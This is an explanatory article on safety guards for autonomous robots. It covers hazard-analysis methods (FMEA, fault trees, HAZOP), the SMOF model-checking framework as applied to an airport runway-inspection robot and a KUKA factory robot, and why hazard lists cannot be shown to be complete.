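# Safety guards, hazard lists and the systems-theoretic critique

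## Guards, hazards and the methods that list them

A guard is a simple safety layer that runs separately from a more complex controller, monitors a few variables and intervenes when one of them crosses a set limit. The controller is whatever decides how the machine behaves, such as the program that plans a robot's route. The simplest kind of guard is an interlock, such as the switch that cuts the power to an industrial press when someone opens its access door. Robots and drones have more elaborate guards, usually called safety monitors. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, lists several other names from the literature, including safety bag, guardian agent and emergency layer.

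A guard's rules usually come from a hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, a fast-moving robot is a hazard because a person may be in its way. Analysts list the hazards before the machine goes into service, and engineers turn the entries into rules. A recent example is Schirmer (2026), which shows how to translate aviation safety documents into monitors for drones.

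### Why engineers put a simple layer beneath a complex one

The software of an autonomous robot is too complicated to assume it has no faults. Testing alone can't be relied on to find them all, because a robot that moves among people can meet an unlimited number of situations and testers can stage only some. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* therefore proposes a separate channel that observes part of the system and can trigger protective actions.

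The guard should be separate from the controller so that the controller's errors don't spread to it. Masson cites a tour-guide robot that worked for five months with protections that included an independent guard on its own hardware. Another design in the same survey can block commands to the motors, but it uses the same information about the surroundings as the controller, so one wrong reading can make both fail.

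An independent guard outside the controller has less information and fewer ways to act than checks built into the controller, and it may detect problems later. But it can stay small enough for engineers to build and examine to a strict standard, which they want for the last barrier before an accident.

### The four parts of a guard

A small wheeled robot might carry boxes around a workshop. Its controller plans routes and drives the motor. A guard on a separate circuit reads a speed sensor and a switch behind the front bumper, and can cut the motor and apply a brake.

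The guard's first part is its hazard list, which here has two entries: the robot travels fast enough to injure someone it hits, and the robot keeps pushing after it has touched someone. The second part is the set of observed variables, the wheel speed and the state of the switch. The guard can use a hazard only if engineers can restate it as a condition on such variables, which Masson calls a safety invariant. "Speed stays below 1 metre per second" meets this requirement, but "the robot must not injure anyone" does not, because no sensor measures it.

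Engineers set the guard's trigger below the speed limit, because a guard that waited until the robot reached the limit would act too late. Suppose the robot can gain at most 1 metre per second in each second, and the guard needs a tenth of a second to detect the speed and apply the brake. The speed can rise by 0.1 metres per second in that time, so a limit of 1 metre per second requires a trigger of 0.9 or lower. The margin therefore depends on worst-case estimates of the robot's acceleration and the guard's delay. The bumper rule has no such margin because the bumper's switch closes only on contact, so the rule can limit the pushing but cannot prevent the touch.

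The last part is the set of interventions. Masson separates actions, which change the state of the machine (braking), from interlocks, which forbid a change (refusing a command to accelerate). Either kind can be too restrictive. A guard that kept the brake on permanently would satisfy both rules but make the robot useless. Permissiveness is how much a guard leaves the system able to do its work. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* requires, at minimum, that a mobile robot always be able to return to a speed above zero.

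Three of these parts are ordinary engineering once the hazard list exists. The list comes from methods several decades old, of which FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP are the most widely used.

### FMEA: start from a part

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst considers how each part can fail and traces the effects of each failure up to the whole machine. A few lines of an FMEA for the workshop robot look like this:

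| Part | How it fails | Effect on the robot | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper switch | Stays open when pressed | No signal reaches the guard; the robot keeps pushing | Yes |
| Bumper switch | Stays closed | The brake stays on and the robot cannot move | Rarely |
| Brake | Does not grip | The robot rolls on after contact | Yes |
| Brake | Grips without a command | The robot stops where it is | Depends on the place |
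| Speed sensor | Reads too low | The guard brakes late or never | Yes |

Sorting failures by their effect can change a risk estimate substantially. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) works through an example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An analyst who assumes that any failure brings the system down adds the two chances and gets 2 in 1,000. But 90 per cent of the failures leave an amplifier open, which does no harm while the other works. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, which always bring the system down. The remaining 5 per cent are spread across 28 other modes, and the analyst cautiously assumes that these do too. Counting only these last two groups lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000.

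FMEA examines single failures of known parts, so its table omits pairs of failures that are dangerous only in combination. NASA acknowledges this limit and also warns that the work can decay into filling in forms. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a Finnish report on control systems for nuclear plants, describes a further difficulty with software. Manufacturers and operators know from experience how a valve or a relay fails, but the failure modes of software components are generally unknown, so the analyst depends on the judgement of software experts. FMEA is therefore weakest on the complex controller that made the guard necessary.

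### Fault trees: start from the accident

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from effect to cause. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set it out in *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's handbook updates theirs. The analyst picks one unwanted event, called the top event, and identifies its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, in deliberately small steps, until the remaining events don't need to be broken down further.

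For the robot, let the top event be "the robot keeps pushing after it touches a person". Its immediate causes are that the bumper switch gives no signal, or that the brake does not grip. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them. Now fit a second switch behind the same bumper, wired so that either switch can trigger the brake. The signal is lost only if both switches fail, and an AND gate joins those two failures:

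- robot keeps pushing = brake fails OR (switch 1 fails AND switch 2 fails)

The smallest combinations of events that produce the top event are its minimal cut sets. This tree has two, the brake alone and the two switches together. A cut set with a single member is a weak point, because that one failure is enough to produce the top event. The number of cut sets grows quickly, and Teikari's example of two pumps with four possible faults each already has sixteen.

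With probabilities attached, the gates become arithmetic. For independent events A and B:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that on any one contact a switch fails with probability 0.001 and the brake with probability 0.002. With one switch, the top event has probability 0.001 + 0.002 − 0.000002 = 0.002998, or about 3 in 1,000. With two switches, the chance of losing the signal falls to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the probability of the top event is about 2 in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the brake. The tree therefore shows, before anyone buys a third switch, that it would be a waste of money.

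Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the two switches fail independently, and two identical switches behind one strip of rubber may well not. Water can get into both, or the same technician can wire both wrongly. If the second switch fails along with the first in just 1 per cent of cases, the chance of losing both is about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, ten times the earlier figure. Here the total hardly changes, because the brake still accounts for most of it. The effect is much larger in systems that rely on redundancy. In a NASA example, three redundant components each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion times. If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause that disables all three, the figure rises to one in 100,000, an increase by a factor of 10,000.

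Dependence between failures is less of a problem at OR gates, where the sum of the probabilities is never too low, than at AND gates, where the probabilities are multiplied. The case for having a guard relies on an AND gate, because someone gets hurt only if the controller errs and the guard fails. A shared battery or sensor undermines that multiplication in the same way as the wet bumper.

A fault tree's logic does not make it complete. According to NASA, a tree includes only the faults that contribute to the chosen top event and that the analyst judged realistic. Analysts also cannot draw a tree for an accident they have not thought of.

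### HAZOP: start from what should happen

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team takes a description of normal operation and applies guide words to each element of it. Teikari describes a deviation as a guide word plus a parameter, so "more" and "pressure" give "pressure too high". The team then looks for each deviation's causes, consequences and existing safeguards. One element of the robot is the guard's braking after a contact, for which the method gives lines such as these.

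| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The brake never engages | The robot keeps pushing |
| Late | The brake engages half a second after contact | At 0.9 metres per second, up to 45 centimetres of further pushing |
| More | The brake grips harder than intended | The boxes slide off the front |
| Part of | Only the left wheel brakes | The robot swings round into whatever is beside it |

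The first line repeats what FMEA found. The third is new and can happen without any part breaking, because a strong brake and a loosely stacked load are enough to cause it. HAZOP looks for departures from the intended behaviour, which include more than failures. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies it to a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up. One condition for standing up was that the robot is in front of the patient. Combining that condition with the guide word "no" gave a scenario in which the patient falls after trying to stand while the robot is out of position.

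A broad search for hazards takes a lot of work. That single task had nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each produced 54 deviations to consider. Guiochet acknowledges that the number of combinations can become very large, that the results suffer when the boundary of the study is vague, and that much depends on who is on the team. The guide words prompt the team's imagination, but the team still has to think of specific events, such as the boxes sliding.

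Engineers often combine the three methods because each starts in a different place. NASA recommends working both backward from accidents and forward from causes, but it rejects assembling a fault tree from FMEA tables, because the tables lack the tree's logical structure.

### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause losses. A system can therefore be safe with unreliable parts or unsafe with reliable ones. A bumper switch that sticks closed is unreliable, for example, but a robot that cannot move because of it is safe in most places. This distinction is central to *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, and to the accident model STAMP and the analysis method STPA that Leveson built on it.

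For the opposite case, suppose the guard is specified to release the brake as soon as the switch opens, and the controller is specified to resume its route after any stop. The robot touches someone's leg and halts. The person shifts back a little, the switch opens, the brake releases, and the robot drives into the leg again. Every part met its specification, and the harm came from their combination. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which some part breaks its specification.

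Leveson also argues that the older methods, including HAZOP, assume that accidents come from component failures. That is fair to FMEA, which starts only from such failures, but less fair to HAZOP and fault tree analysis. The sliding boxes were a HAZOP finding, and NASA distinguishes a failure from a fault, using the example of a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant commanded it to. The bridge did not fail, yet the event belongs in the fault tree. Still, a team working through a parts list may not think of all the hazards these methods allow it to include.

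A guard is partly protected against such gaps because its rules concern states rather than causes. The speed rule brakes the robot when it goes too fast, whether the cause is a broken sensor in the controller, a bad plan or a steep ramp. But the rule exists only because somebody listed speed as a hazard. Nobody listed setting off again while a person is still in the way, so the guard brakes each time the robot hits the person's leg but does nothing to prevent the next contact. This leaves open what a guard protects against when its list is incomplete or when the danger is not a failure.

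## How a hazard list becomes guard rules: an airport inspection robot

SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework) is a method and software tool from LAAS-CNRS for turning entries on a hazard list into a guard's rules. Masson applied it to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to inspect airport runway lights.

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends checking the brightness of runway lights every month, and an airfield whose lights are too dim cannot accept traffic. People usually take the measurements between 1 and 4 in the morning, and repeated exposure to bright lamps in the dark can strain their eyes. Sterela's robot is a four-wheel-drive platform with a light sensor on a support extending to one side. The sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator at the end of the runway supervises with a tablet and cannot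 see the robot.

### From 1,623 deviations to ten hazards

The hazard list came from HAZOP-UML, Guiochet's version of HAZOP, which applies the guide words to diagrams of a robot's tasks. The analysts described five tasks, or use cases, and wrote down 24 conditions that must hold before, during or after a task. They also drew the tasks as sequences of messages, such as "load the map", "move to runway 1" and "follow the line", with 47 messages in total.

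Combining guide words with these elements gave 1,623 deviations. If analysts applied all six guide words that Guiochet lists for conditions to every condition, the conditions produced only 144 deviations and the messages produced the other 1,479, about 31 each. Each message produces so many because analysts separately consider errors in its timing, its place in the sequence and its parameters.

Most of the combinations revealed no deviation with consequences. The analysts could give 226 combinations a concrete meaning for this robot, and 97 of those had consequences of some severity. One serious deviation came from combining "load the map" with "other than". The operator loads the wrong map, the robot plans its route from it, and the route crosses an area that the robot must never enter. Combining "move to runway 1" with the same guide word gives a deviation in which the robot goes to work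 on a runway where planes may be landing. Masson extracted ten highly critical hazards from the 97.

| Hazard | What deals with it |
|---|---|
| H1. Planes can still use the runway | Operating rule |
| H2. The battery holds too little charge | Operating rule |
| H3. The robot checks the lights wrongly | Operating rule |
| H4. No operator is on hand | Operating rule |
| H5. The robot drops debris on the runway | Mechanical design |
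| H6. The robot moves dangerously fast | Guard |
| H7. The robot falls while people load or unload it | Operating rule |
| H8. Nobody can clear the robot off the runway | Guard |
| H9. The robot enters a prohibited zone | Guard |
| H10. The robot hits an obstacle | Guard |

Under SMOF, the guard handles only the hazards it has some means of preventing, which here were four of the ten. Five others became operating rules, which are instructions to people. For example, the control tower has to confirm which runway the robot will inspect, so that nothing else happens there at the same time. The tenth hazard, debris, is dealt with in the robot's mechanical design. The list excludes dangers such as electric shock and sharp edges because HAZOP-UML covers only hazards that arise from the robot's tasks. Engineers treat the rest by other means.

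Which hazards the guard should handle is partly a choice. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies*, a web page about the same robot, lists five invariants, including that the robot must not fall. In Masson's table, an operating rule covers falls instead.

### From a hazard to an invariant

The guard's four hazards were still in ordinary language, and each had to become a safety invariant. Dangerous speed took one step, which was to require that the speed v stay below a maximum, vmax. It took several steps to convert H8, the hazard of a robot that nobody can clear off the runway.

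The first plan for an emergency landing was for the robot to drive itself off the runway. Engineers would have had to certify the navigation, sensors, motors and battery to rely on this. The robot cannot measure its remaining charge precisely, so it might stop halfway. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is. The robot regularly reports its position, and Masson assumes these reports are correct, so the operator can lose track of it only if communication fails. The invariant became that the robot must not move while communication is down. The guard observes how long the link has been down and whether the robot is moving, and it stops the robot as soon as the link drops.

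The finished rule keeps the robot where the operator can find it, but the operator still has to reach it in time to clear the runway. Masson notes that no method exists yet for this kind of reformulation, which analysts do by hand and from experience. LAAS-CNRS words the same invariant more loosely, forbidding the robot to travel a long distance after losing contact. A guard built to that wording would let the robot keep moving for a while, so one entry on the hazard list can lead to two different guards.

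### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

Once an invariant exists, SMOF divides the robot's possible states into three groups. For the speed limit the division is:

| Code | Speed | Type of state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below vmax minus a margin | Safe |
| 1 | Within the margin | Warning |
| 2 | At vmax or above | Catastrophic |

A catastrophic state is one that violates the invariant. SMOF assumes that harm then follows at once and that nothing can undo it. A warning state is one step from a catastrophic state, and the guard has to act there. Engineers calculate the width of the margin from the robot's acceleration and the guard's delay, as for the workshop robot. In an example in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, the limit is 3 metres per second and the guard brakes above 2.

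The engineers then describe which steps between states are physically possible. Speed changes continuously, so it can go from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2, but it cannot jump from 0 to 2. SMOF allows every step that the engineers do not exclude. The model does not describe the controller, so it allows the controller to accelerate at any moment, whether or not there is a good reason to.

The last input is the list of interventions. Each has an effect, which removes some of the possible steps, and may have preconditions, which must hold for the effect to be certain. Braking keeps the speed from rising into the next band. Its precondition is that the speed has only just entered the margin. If the robot had already spent some time there, its speed could be just below vmax, and the brake would not take hold in time.

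The engineers write three lines of code for this invariant to define the speed bands, the catastrophic state and the brake. The tool returns a single solution, which is to brake if the speed is within the margin.

### How the tool tests a rule

In SMOF, a strategy is a complete set of rules for one invariant. Each strategy must satisfy two kinds of property, both written in computation tree logic, which represents the possible ways events could unfold as branches of a tree.

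- Safety: AG(not cata)
- Permissiveness: AG(EF(state)), for every state that is not catastrophic

In the safety property, A means "on every branch", G means "at every point along it", and "Cata" stands for the catastrophic states. The formula therefore means that the robot never enters a catastrophic state, whatever happens.

In the permissiveness property, E means "on at least one branch" and F means "at some point", so EF(state) is true if the robot has some way of reaching that state. With AG in front, this must be true at every point on every branch, so the robot can still reach the state from wherever it is. Masson calls this universal permissiveness. The reasoning is that a robot that can still reach all its harmless states can still do its work.

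The braking rule has both properties. It removes the step from 1 to 2, so the robot cannot reach the catastrophic state but can still move between 0 and 1. A permanently applied brake would not be permissive, because the robot could never reach state 1.

The model-checking program NuSMV tests strategies by examining every state that the model can reach. Deciding which strategies to test is harder, because a strategy can assign any combination of the available interventions to each warning state. Two interventions give four options per warning state (neither, either one, or both), so a model with 16 warning states has 4 to the power of 16, or about 4.3 billion, possible strategies. SMOF therefore builds a strategy one warning state at a time and abandons it as soon as a check shows that no way of completing it can succeed.

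### A zone the robot must not enter

The tool found no solution for the prohibited-zone rule, although the rule looks as simple as the speed limit. The guard observes whether the robot is moving and whether it is far from the zone, close to it or inside it. Its only intervention is a full stop. The obvious rule is to stop the robot when it comes close.

That rule is safe but fails the permissiveness test. Once the robot has stopped close to the zone, its distance stays "close", which keeps the full stop in force. The robot can never move or be far from the zone again, so AG(EF(state)) is false for those states. The tool had no other intervention to try.

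Masson relaxed the requirement to what SMOF calls simple permissiveness, which is EF(state) without the AG. Every harmless state must be reachable from the robot's starting point, but it need not stay reachable after the guard intervenes. The obvious rule meets this weaker requirement, but after an intervention a person has to go to the robot, move it back to an authorised area and restart it. Masson considers this acceptable because a controller that has brought the robot so close to a prohibited zone is probably malfunctioning.

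This relaxation applies to every state at once, so an engineer who switches to simple permissiveness learns that a strategy exists but not which abilities the robot loses. A lost state may be trivial, or it may be the one the robot was built to reach. LAAS-CNRS reports that when the tool finds no solution, the more demanding default version of permissiveness is often the reason.

Masson's thesis therefore adds two tools. One lists the states that a strategy makes unreachable and identifies the intervention responsible. The other, also the subject of *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, lets engineers name the functions the robot needs and set a separate requirement for each. For the prohibited zone, they named moving and stopping. The diagnosis showed that the robot could not move again after a full stop close to the zone. They relaxed the requirement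 for moving and kept the full requirement for stopping. The same rule as before then met the requirements, with its restriction on movement now recorded.

### Lamps that the robot must approach but not hit

The collision invariant was much harder, because the robot's job requires it to drive very close to obstacles. Its sensor has to pass directly over the lamps without the robot hitting them, and the robot must keep well away from people.

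Sterela's design had two laser scanners low on the platform. They could detect an obstacle but could not tell a lamp, which is at most 20 centimetres high and fits under the sensor, from a person, who does not fit. With those scanners alone, the only safe rule was to let nothing near the sensor, which would have prevented the robot from measuring any lamps. Masson's solution was a third scanner, higher up on the sensor's support. If a low scanner detects something and the high one does not, the obstacle is low.

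The interventions were inadequate too. If the guard can only stop the robot, it has to stop it at every lamp. In most models the robot has no reason to linger in a warning state, but here the warning states are where it does its work. The guard needed a way to let the robot stay beside a lamp while preventing it from getting any closer. After several rounds of discussion with Sterela's engineers, who had to be able to build it reliably, Masson added a second intervention that prevents the robot from steering to the right, the side on which the lamps stand. The tool then found a strategy:

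- if a tall obstacle is close, stop
- if a low obstacle is in the sensor's area and the robot is moving, block steering to the right

The second rule is in force the whole time the robot is measuring lights, so this guard is a permanent part of normal driving.

The strategy assumes that low obstacles, such as lamps, do not move, although a hare sitting next to a lamp could. It treats contact as dangerous only while the robot is moving, because the operator has to be able to walk up and touch it. The stopping distance allows for pedestrians approaching at 5 kilometres per hour but not for vehicles, because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is at work. The guard's margin is therefore correct only if people follow that rule.

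This first model had 16 warning states and was also too simple, because it contained only one obstacle, at a single point. Masson built a second model that divided the robot's surroundings into five zones, any number of which could be occupied at once. It had 94 warning states, and with two interventions there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ possible strategies. The more thorough of the two searches Masson tried could not finish in a realistic time. The faster one, which may skip valid strategies, finished in four minutes and found none.

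Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the simpler model's answer, and the model-checker confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. Checking a strategy is far easier than searching for one. The full stop passes the permissiveness test here, although it failed at the prohibited zone, because in this model a tall obstacle can move away, allowing the robot to move again.

### Checking the rules against each other

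SMOF models each invariant separately, which keeps the models small enough for people to inspect. But the finished guard runs all the rules together, and rules that are safe on their own can conflict. Masson gives the example of a self-driving car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both rules apply at once.

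The engineers merge the models to look for such conflicts. The speed rule divides speed into three bands, while the collision rule depends only on whether the robot is moving, so the merged model needs four bands: stationary, moving below the margin, within the margin, and at or above the limit. An intervention that any rule triggers now takes effect in all the models. The model-checker then tests permissiveness again, since one rule may block states that another left open.

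The merged model reveals some conflicts automatically. If one rule requires the speed to rise and another requires it to fall, the model has no possible next state. It doesn't reveal conflicts that concern something it does not represent. For these, the engineers have to specify which pairs of interventions must never be active together, and the model-checker tests whether any of those pairs can be. This check depends on people recognising the incompatible pairs.

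Sterela's four sets of rules passed. They had little room for conflict, because every intervention slows the robot, stops it or limits its steering.

### A robot with an arm: the KUKA case

An earlier study applied SMOF to a factory robot from the German company KUKA, a mobile base with an arm that picks up boxes of parts and carries them around a workspace shared with people. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, report that the robot's hazard analysis had 100 lines with some severity, which led to 13 invariants, and that the guard could handle seven of these invariants.

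One invariant was that the arm must not extend beyond the base while the robot drives faster than a set speed. If the guard can only brake, it has to do so whenever the robot nears that speed, even if the arm is folded, because the arm might extend just as the speed rises. The robot can then never drive fast. Masson describes two solutions. If the guard can also lock the folded arm, the robot can drive fast while the arm is locked. Or the engineers can decide that carrying boxes does not require high speed and accept the brake alone, which limits the robot's speed but lets the arm move at any time.

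Another invariant was that the robot must not tilt a box it is holding beyond a certain angle, because the boxes are open and parts could fall on someone. At first the guard could only stop the arm from turning, which was not enough because the gripper could pick up a box while the arm was already tilted. The engineers first weakened the invariant to exclude the storage area, where parts would fall from a low height and do little harm. A later version let the guard lock the gripper open while the arm was tilted, so it could enforce the original invariant.

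Masson also used this example to try out a method for suggesting new interventions. One of the resulting strategies was to open the gripper whenever a held box began to tilt too far. This satisfies the tilt invariant, which applies only to boxes the robot is holding. Another invariant prohibits dropping boxes, so the consistency check would have revealed the conflict, but without that invariant the strategy would have passed every test.

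### What the proof covers

When the model-checker accepts a rule, it has proved that the rule enforces the invariant in the model, so no sequence of events that the model allows can lead to a catastrophic state. Because the model contains no assumptions about the controller, the proof holds even if the controller is faulty, untested or too complicated to examine. This is a considerable advantage over testing for an autonomous robot.

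*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* assumes in its proof that the guard has no faults and that its sensors are perfect, and relies on redundancy and conventional verification to achieve this in practice. It also assumes that an intervention always works when its preconditions hold. For a brake, this means that the engineers have allowed for the steepest slope and the strongest pull from the motors. On a steeper slope than they allowed for, the real robot could reach the speed limit with its brake on, which the model excludes.

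When engineers describe the robot's motion, including a false constraint is more dangerous than leaving out a real one. A false constraint removes a step that the real robot can take, so the model-checker never examines what follows that step. Leaving out a real constraint adds steps that could never happen. A rule that is safe in this larger model is also safe in reality, although the results about its permissiveness are no longer reliable.

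Another KUKA example shows how such a constraint can enter. The robot carries boxes on its base and must drive more slowly when loaded, or they slide off. The guard could only brake, and a box might appear on the base at any moment, so the robot would have had to drive slowly all the time. The tool therefore found no acceptable strategy. The researchers then added the assumption that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the base, and the tool returned 32 strategies. They acknowledge that none of these covers a worker who ignores the rules and puts a box there by hand.

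The proof takes the hazard list as given and does not test it. Guiochet states that HAZOP-UML does not identify all hazards. If a hazard were missing from Sterela's list of ten, none of the models would have an invariant or a catastrophic state for it, and the model-checker would still report that the rules are safe.

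## Why a hazard list cannot be shown to be complete

However well engineers build a guard, its rules can miss a hazard for three reasons. The analysts' description of the machine and its surroundings may leave out something the hazard involves. The hazard may arise only when several events coincide, and there may be too many combinations to examine. A faster computer helps with this problem but not with the other two. Or the analysts may have noticed the hazard and set it aside because they thought it minor, unlikely or someone else's responsibility.

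### A complete search of an incomplete model

Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*, used a verification program to look for hazards in a workshop where a robot arm on a mobile base works beside two operators. They divided the workspace into 69 locations and the human body into five segments, and described each task as a series of actions. In the model, the operators can also start late, skip a step or take over the robot's task by mistake. The program searched the sequences of events that the model allows.

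The program found 27 hazards, some more than once, for a total of 60 instances. In one, an operator mistakenly bends down during an inspection and the robot hits the operator's head. About 45 per cent of the hazards involved unintended behaviour of this kind, which an analyst working from the official instructions could easily overlook.

In all 27, the robot either strikes part of the body or traps it. The researchers had defined only these two types of hazard, so the program could not have reported an electric shock or a burn from a hot workpiece, however long it ran. They note that the method extends to other hazards once someone has defined them formally, but people can only define hazards they have already thought of.

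The model also restricts which contact hazards the program can find. An operator can do at most two things at once. When the researchers add a protective measure, such as a limit on the robot's force, the model assumes the measure never fails. The locations have to be fairly large, because a finer division increases the number of states to search. Vicentini and colleagues describe this as trading precision for exhaustiveness.

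Analysts working by hand run out of time much sooner. The airport robot's analysis produced 1,623 deviations, and the analysts considered each on its own. These deviations form about 1.3 million pairs. A team that spent one minute on each pair would need about 11 years of full-time work, and would still not have considered combinations of three.

### Hazards outside the robot's task

*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) argues that nobody can formally guarantee that a hazard list is complete, because neither a system's operating life nor its environment has a fixed boundary. Hazard analysis methods therefore try to cover every logical type of hazard, and analysts must supply the specific events from their knowledge and intuition.

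A finite rule can still cover an unlimited number of cases, as a speed limit covers every possible cause of speeding. But to prove a whole list complete, analysts would need a description of everything around the robot that could lead to harm, and nobody has such a description of a home or a café. British law does not require this proof. Manufacturers must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and they can defend themselves by showing that a harm was not foreseeable. To show this, they need evidence that they searched for hazards systematically.

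The researchers, at Bristol Robotics Laboratory, found that published analyses of robots had looked for hazards mainly within the robot's task. One analysis covered the robotic walker that Guiochet also studied. The walker can cross a room by itself to reach a seated patient, yet the published results included no hazards from other things that might be in the room. An analysis of a therapeutic robot for disabled children had the same gap. The largest analysis they found, of a mobile robot with an arm, went further and covered component failures, risks to users and types of collision.

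The Bristol team ran into this problem in their own work. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they analysed a design for a robot waiter that takes an order, fetches the drink from a bar and delivers it. They used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software, with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late", "coarse" and "subtle". The method worked well on the robot's own errors. For example, they found that when picking up a drink, the arm could smash into the storage compartment door and leave sharp pieces on the floor.

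But the team's discussion kept turning to what else was in the room. If the robot crosses the room too fast, it may overturn a chair or injure a child, and the team could not judge the severity without knowing which. The guide words did not prompt the team to list such things, because the team applied them to the robot's internal functions. The only external objects on the list were those the task already mentioned. The researchers warn that a set of guide words can look so complete that a manufacturer believes the resulting hazard list is complete too.

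They therefore distinguish mission tasks, which the robot performs to do its job, from non-mission tasks, which it needs in order to exist safely in its surroundings. If the robot's mission task is to fetch a drink, avoiding a dropped bag on the way is a non-mission task. A driverless railway has few non-mission tasks because its designers keep other things off the track. A robot in a café has no such protection, and the researchers suspect that most of the tasks it must be able to do are non-mission tasks.

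### The environmental survey and its trials

One proposed remedy, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, starts with a list of what the robot could encounter in its surroundings. Analysts build the list using guide words for kinds of places, objects and agents. For each entry, they consider how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what harm would follow and what could prevent it. The examples in this table come from a study of a guide robot for a care home.

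| Group | Guide words | Examples in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, surfaces and features; ambient conditions; other | Lift, polished floor, full-height mirror, fire sprinklers |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface, volumetric | Cooker, doorstep, spilt marbles, wheelchair |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child playing with the robot |

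The researchers argue that their classification is logically complete because a robot perceives any object's shape as a point, a line, a surface or a volume, and anything that moves does so either purposefully or not. They admit that the choice of categories is arbitrary. Even a complete set of categories does not ensure that every hazard is listed. Spilt marbles belong under "surface", but an analyst who does not think of them can fill in that row with other things and never notice the omission.

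Dogramadzi and colleagues report three small trials. In the first, four people at a workshop in September 2011 spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They identified many safety requirements, including some for doorsteps, which could make the robot fall and hit someone. They needed the researchers' help to finish and ignored one column of the worksheet because they found it hard to fill in.

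A second group at the workshop analysed a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. Their worksheet covered burning rooms and sheer drops. For the drops, they suggested sensors mounted high on the robot and hooks at the back to catch the edge. Participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. But none of the researchers or supervisors on this project had enough experience of search and rescue to be confident in the results.

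The care-home study was the most extensive of the three. A master's student brainstormed a list of the robot's surroundings, without surveying a real care home, and analysed some of the entries in detail. For a staircase, the student considered that the robot might fail to notice the steps and fall on someone, and proposed measures such as a floor-facing sensor and a baby gate at the top.

These trials show that people can use the method and that it directs their attention to the surroundings. They do not show what share of the hazards it finds, because the researchers had no independent list to compare with the results. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the method to support a claim of reasonable foresight only for fairly simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. For more sophisticated robots, they think identifying every interaction by hand would be prohibitively expensive and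 the robot would have to recognise new hazards while it operates. The problem is even harder if the tasks are not fixed in advance.

Testing the guard cannot show that the hazard list is complete either. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) developed a guard from a hazard analysis at the same laboratory and tested it on a simulated robot by introducing faults into the sensors and controllers. The guard consistently identified and handled faults introduced into a controller. Such a test can reveal a badly written rule, but not a hazard that neither the analysts nor the testers thought of.

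### Hazards that analysts notice and set aside

The robot waiter's designers also made assumptions that removed hazards before the analysis began. They assumed that drinks would come in plastic bottles or stiff cups with lids, and that the robot needed no special behaviour for a hot drink. A lid makes scalding less likely, but having assumed this, the team had no reason to consider whether the robot should carry tea more carefully than water. They also assumed that spills at the bar would drain away or staff would clean them up promptly, so none would reach the café floor. The workshop participants later listed liquid and broken glass on the floor as a hazard, because the robot could slip and fall.

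Teams can also agree that a hazard exists but disagree about its severity. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply vehicle-mounted equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. The final lists shared 35 hazards, and the contractors gave 23 of them the same severity. Two others were rated negligible on one list and catastrophic on the other. Most of the disagreements came from differences between the designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. A low rating without such an explanation may be a mistake.

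The method of analysis also affects the ranking. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) summarise the European ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. A team's ranking of dangerous scenarios could depend on whether it used a probabilistic approach, which takes likelihood into account, or a deterministic one. Rankings matter for a guard because engineers usually write rules only for the most serious hazards on the list, as they did for the airport robot.

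### How much analysts find

Since nobody has a complete list of hazards, researchers measure coverage against a substitute, such as accident reports, an expert's checklist or another team's results. Each substitute is incomplete, so coverage percentages measured against different substitutes are not directly comparable.

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged whether analysts would have identified each contributing factor by applying four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, one for operators' errors and one for management failures.

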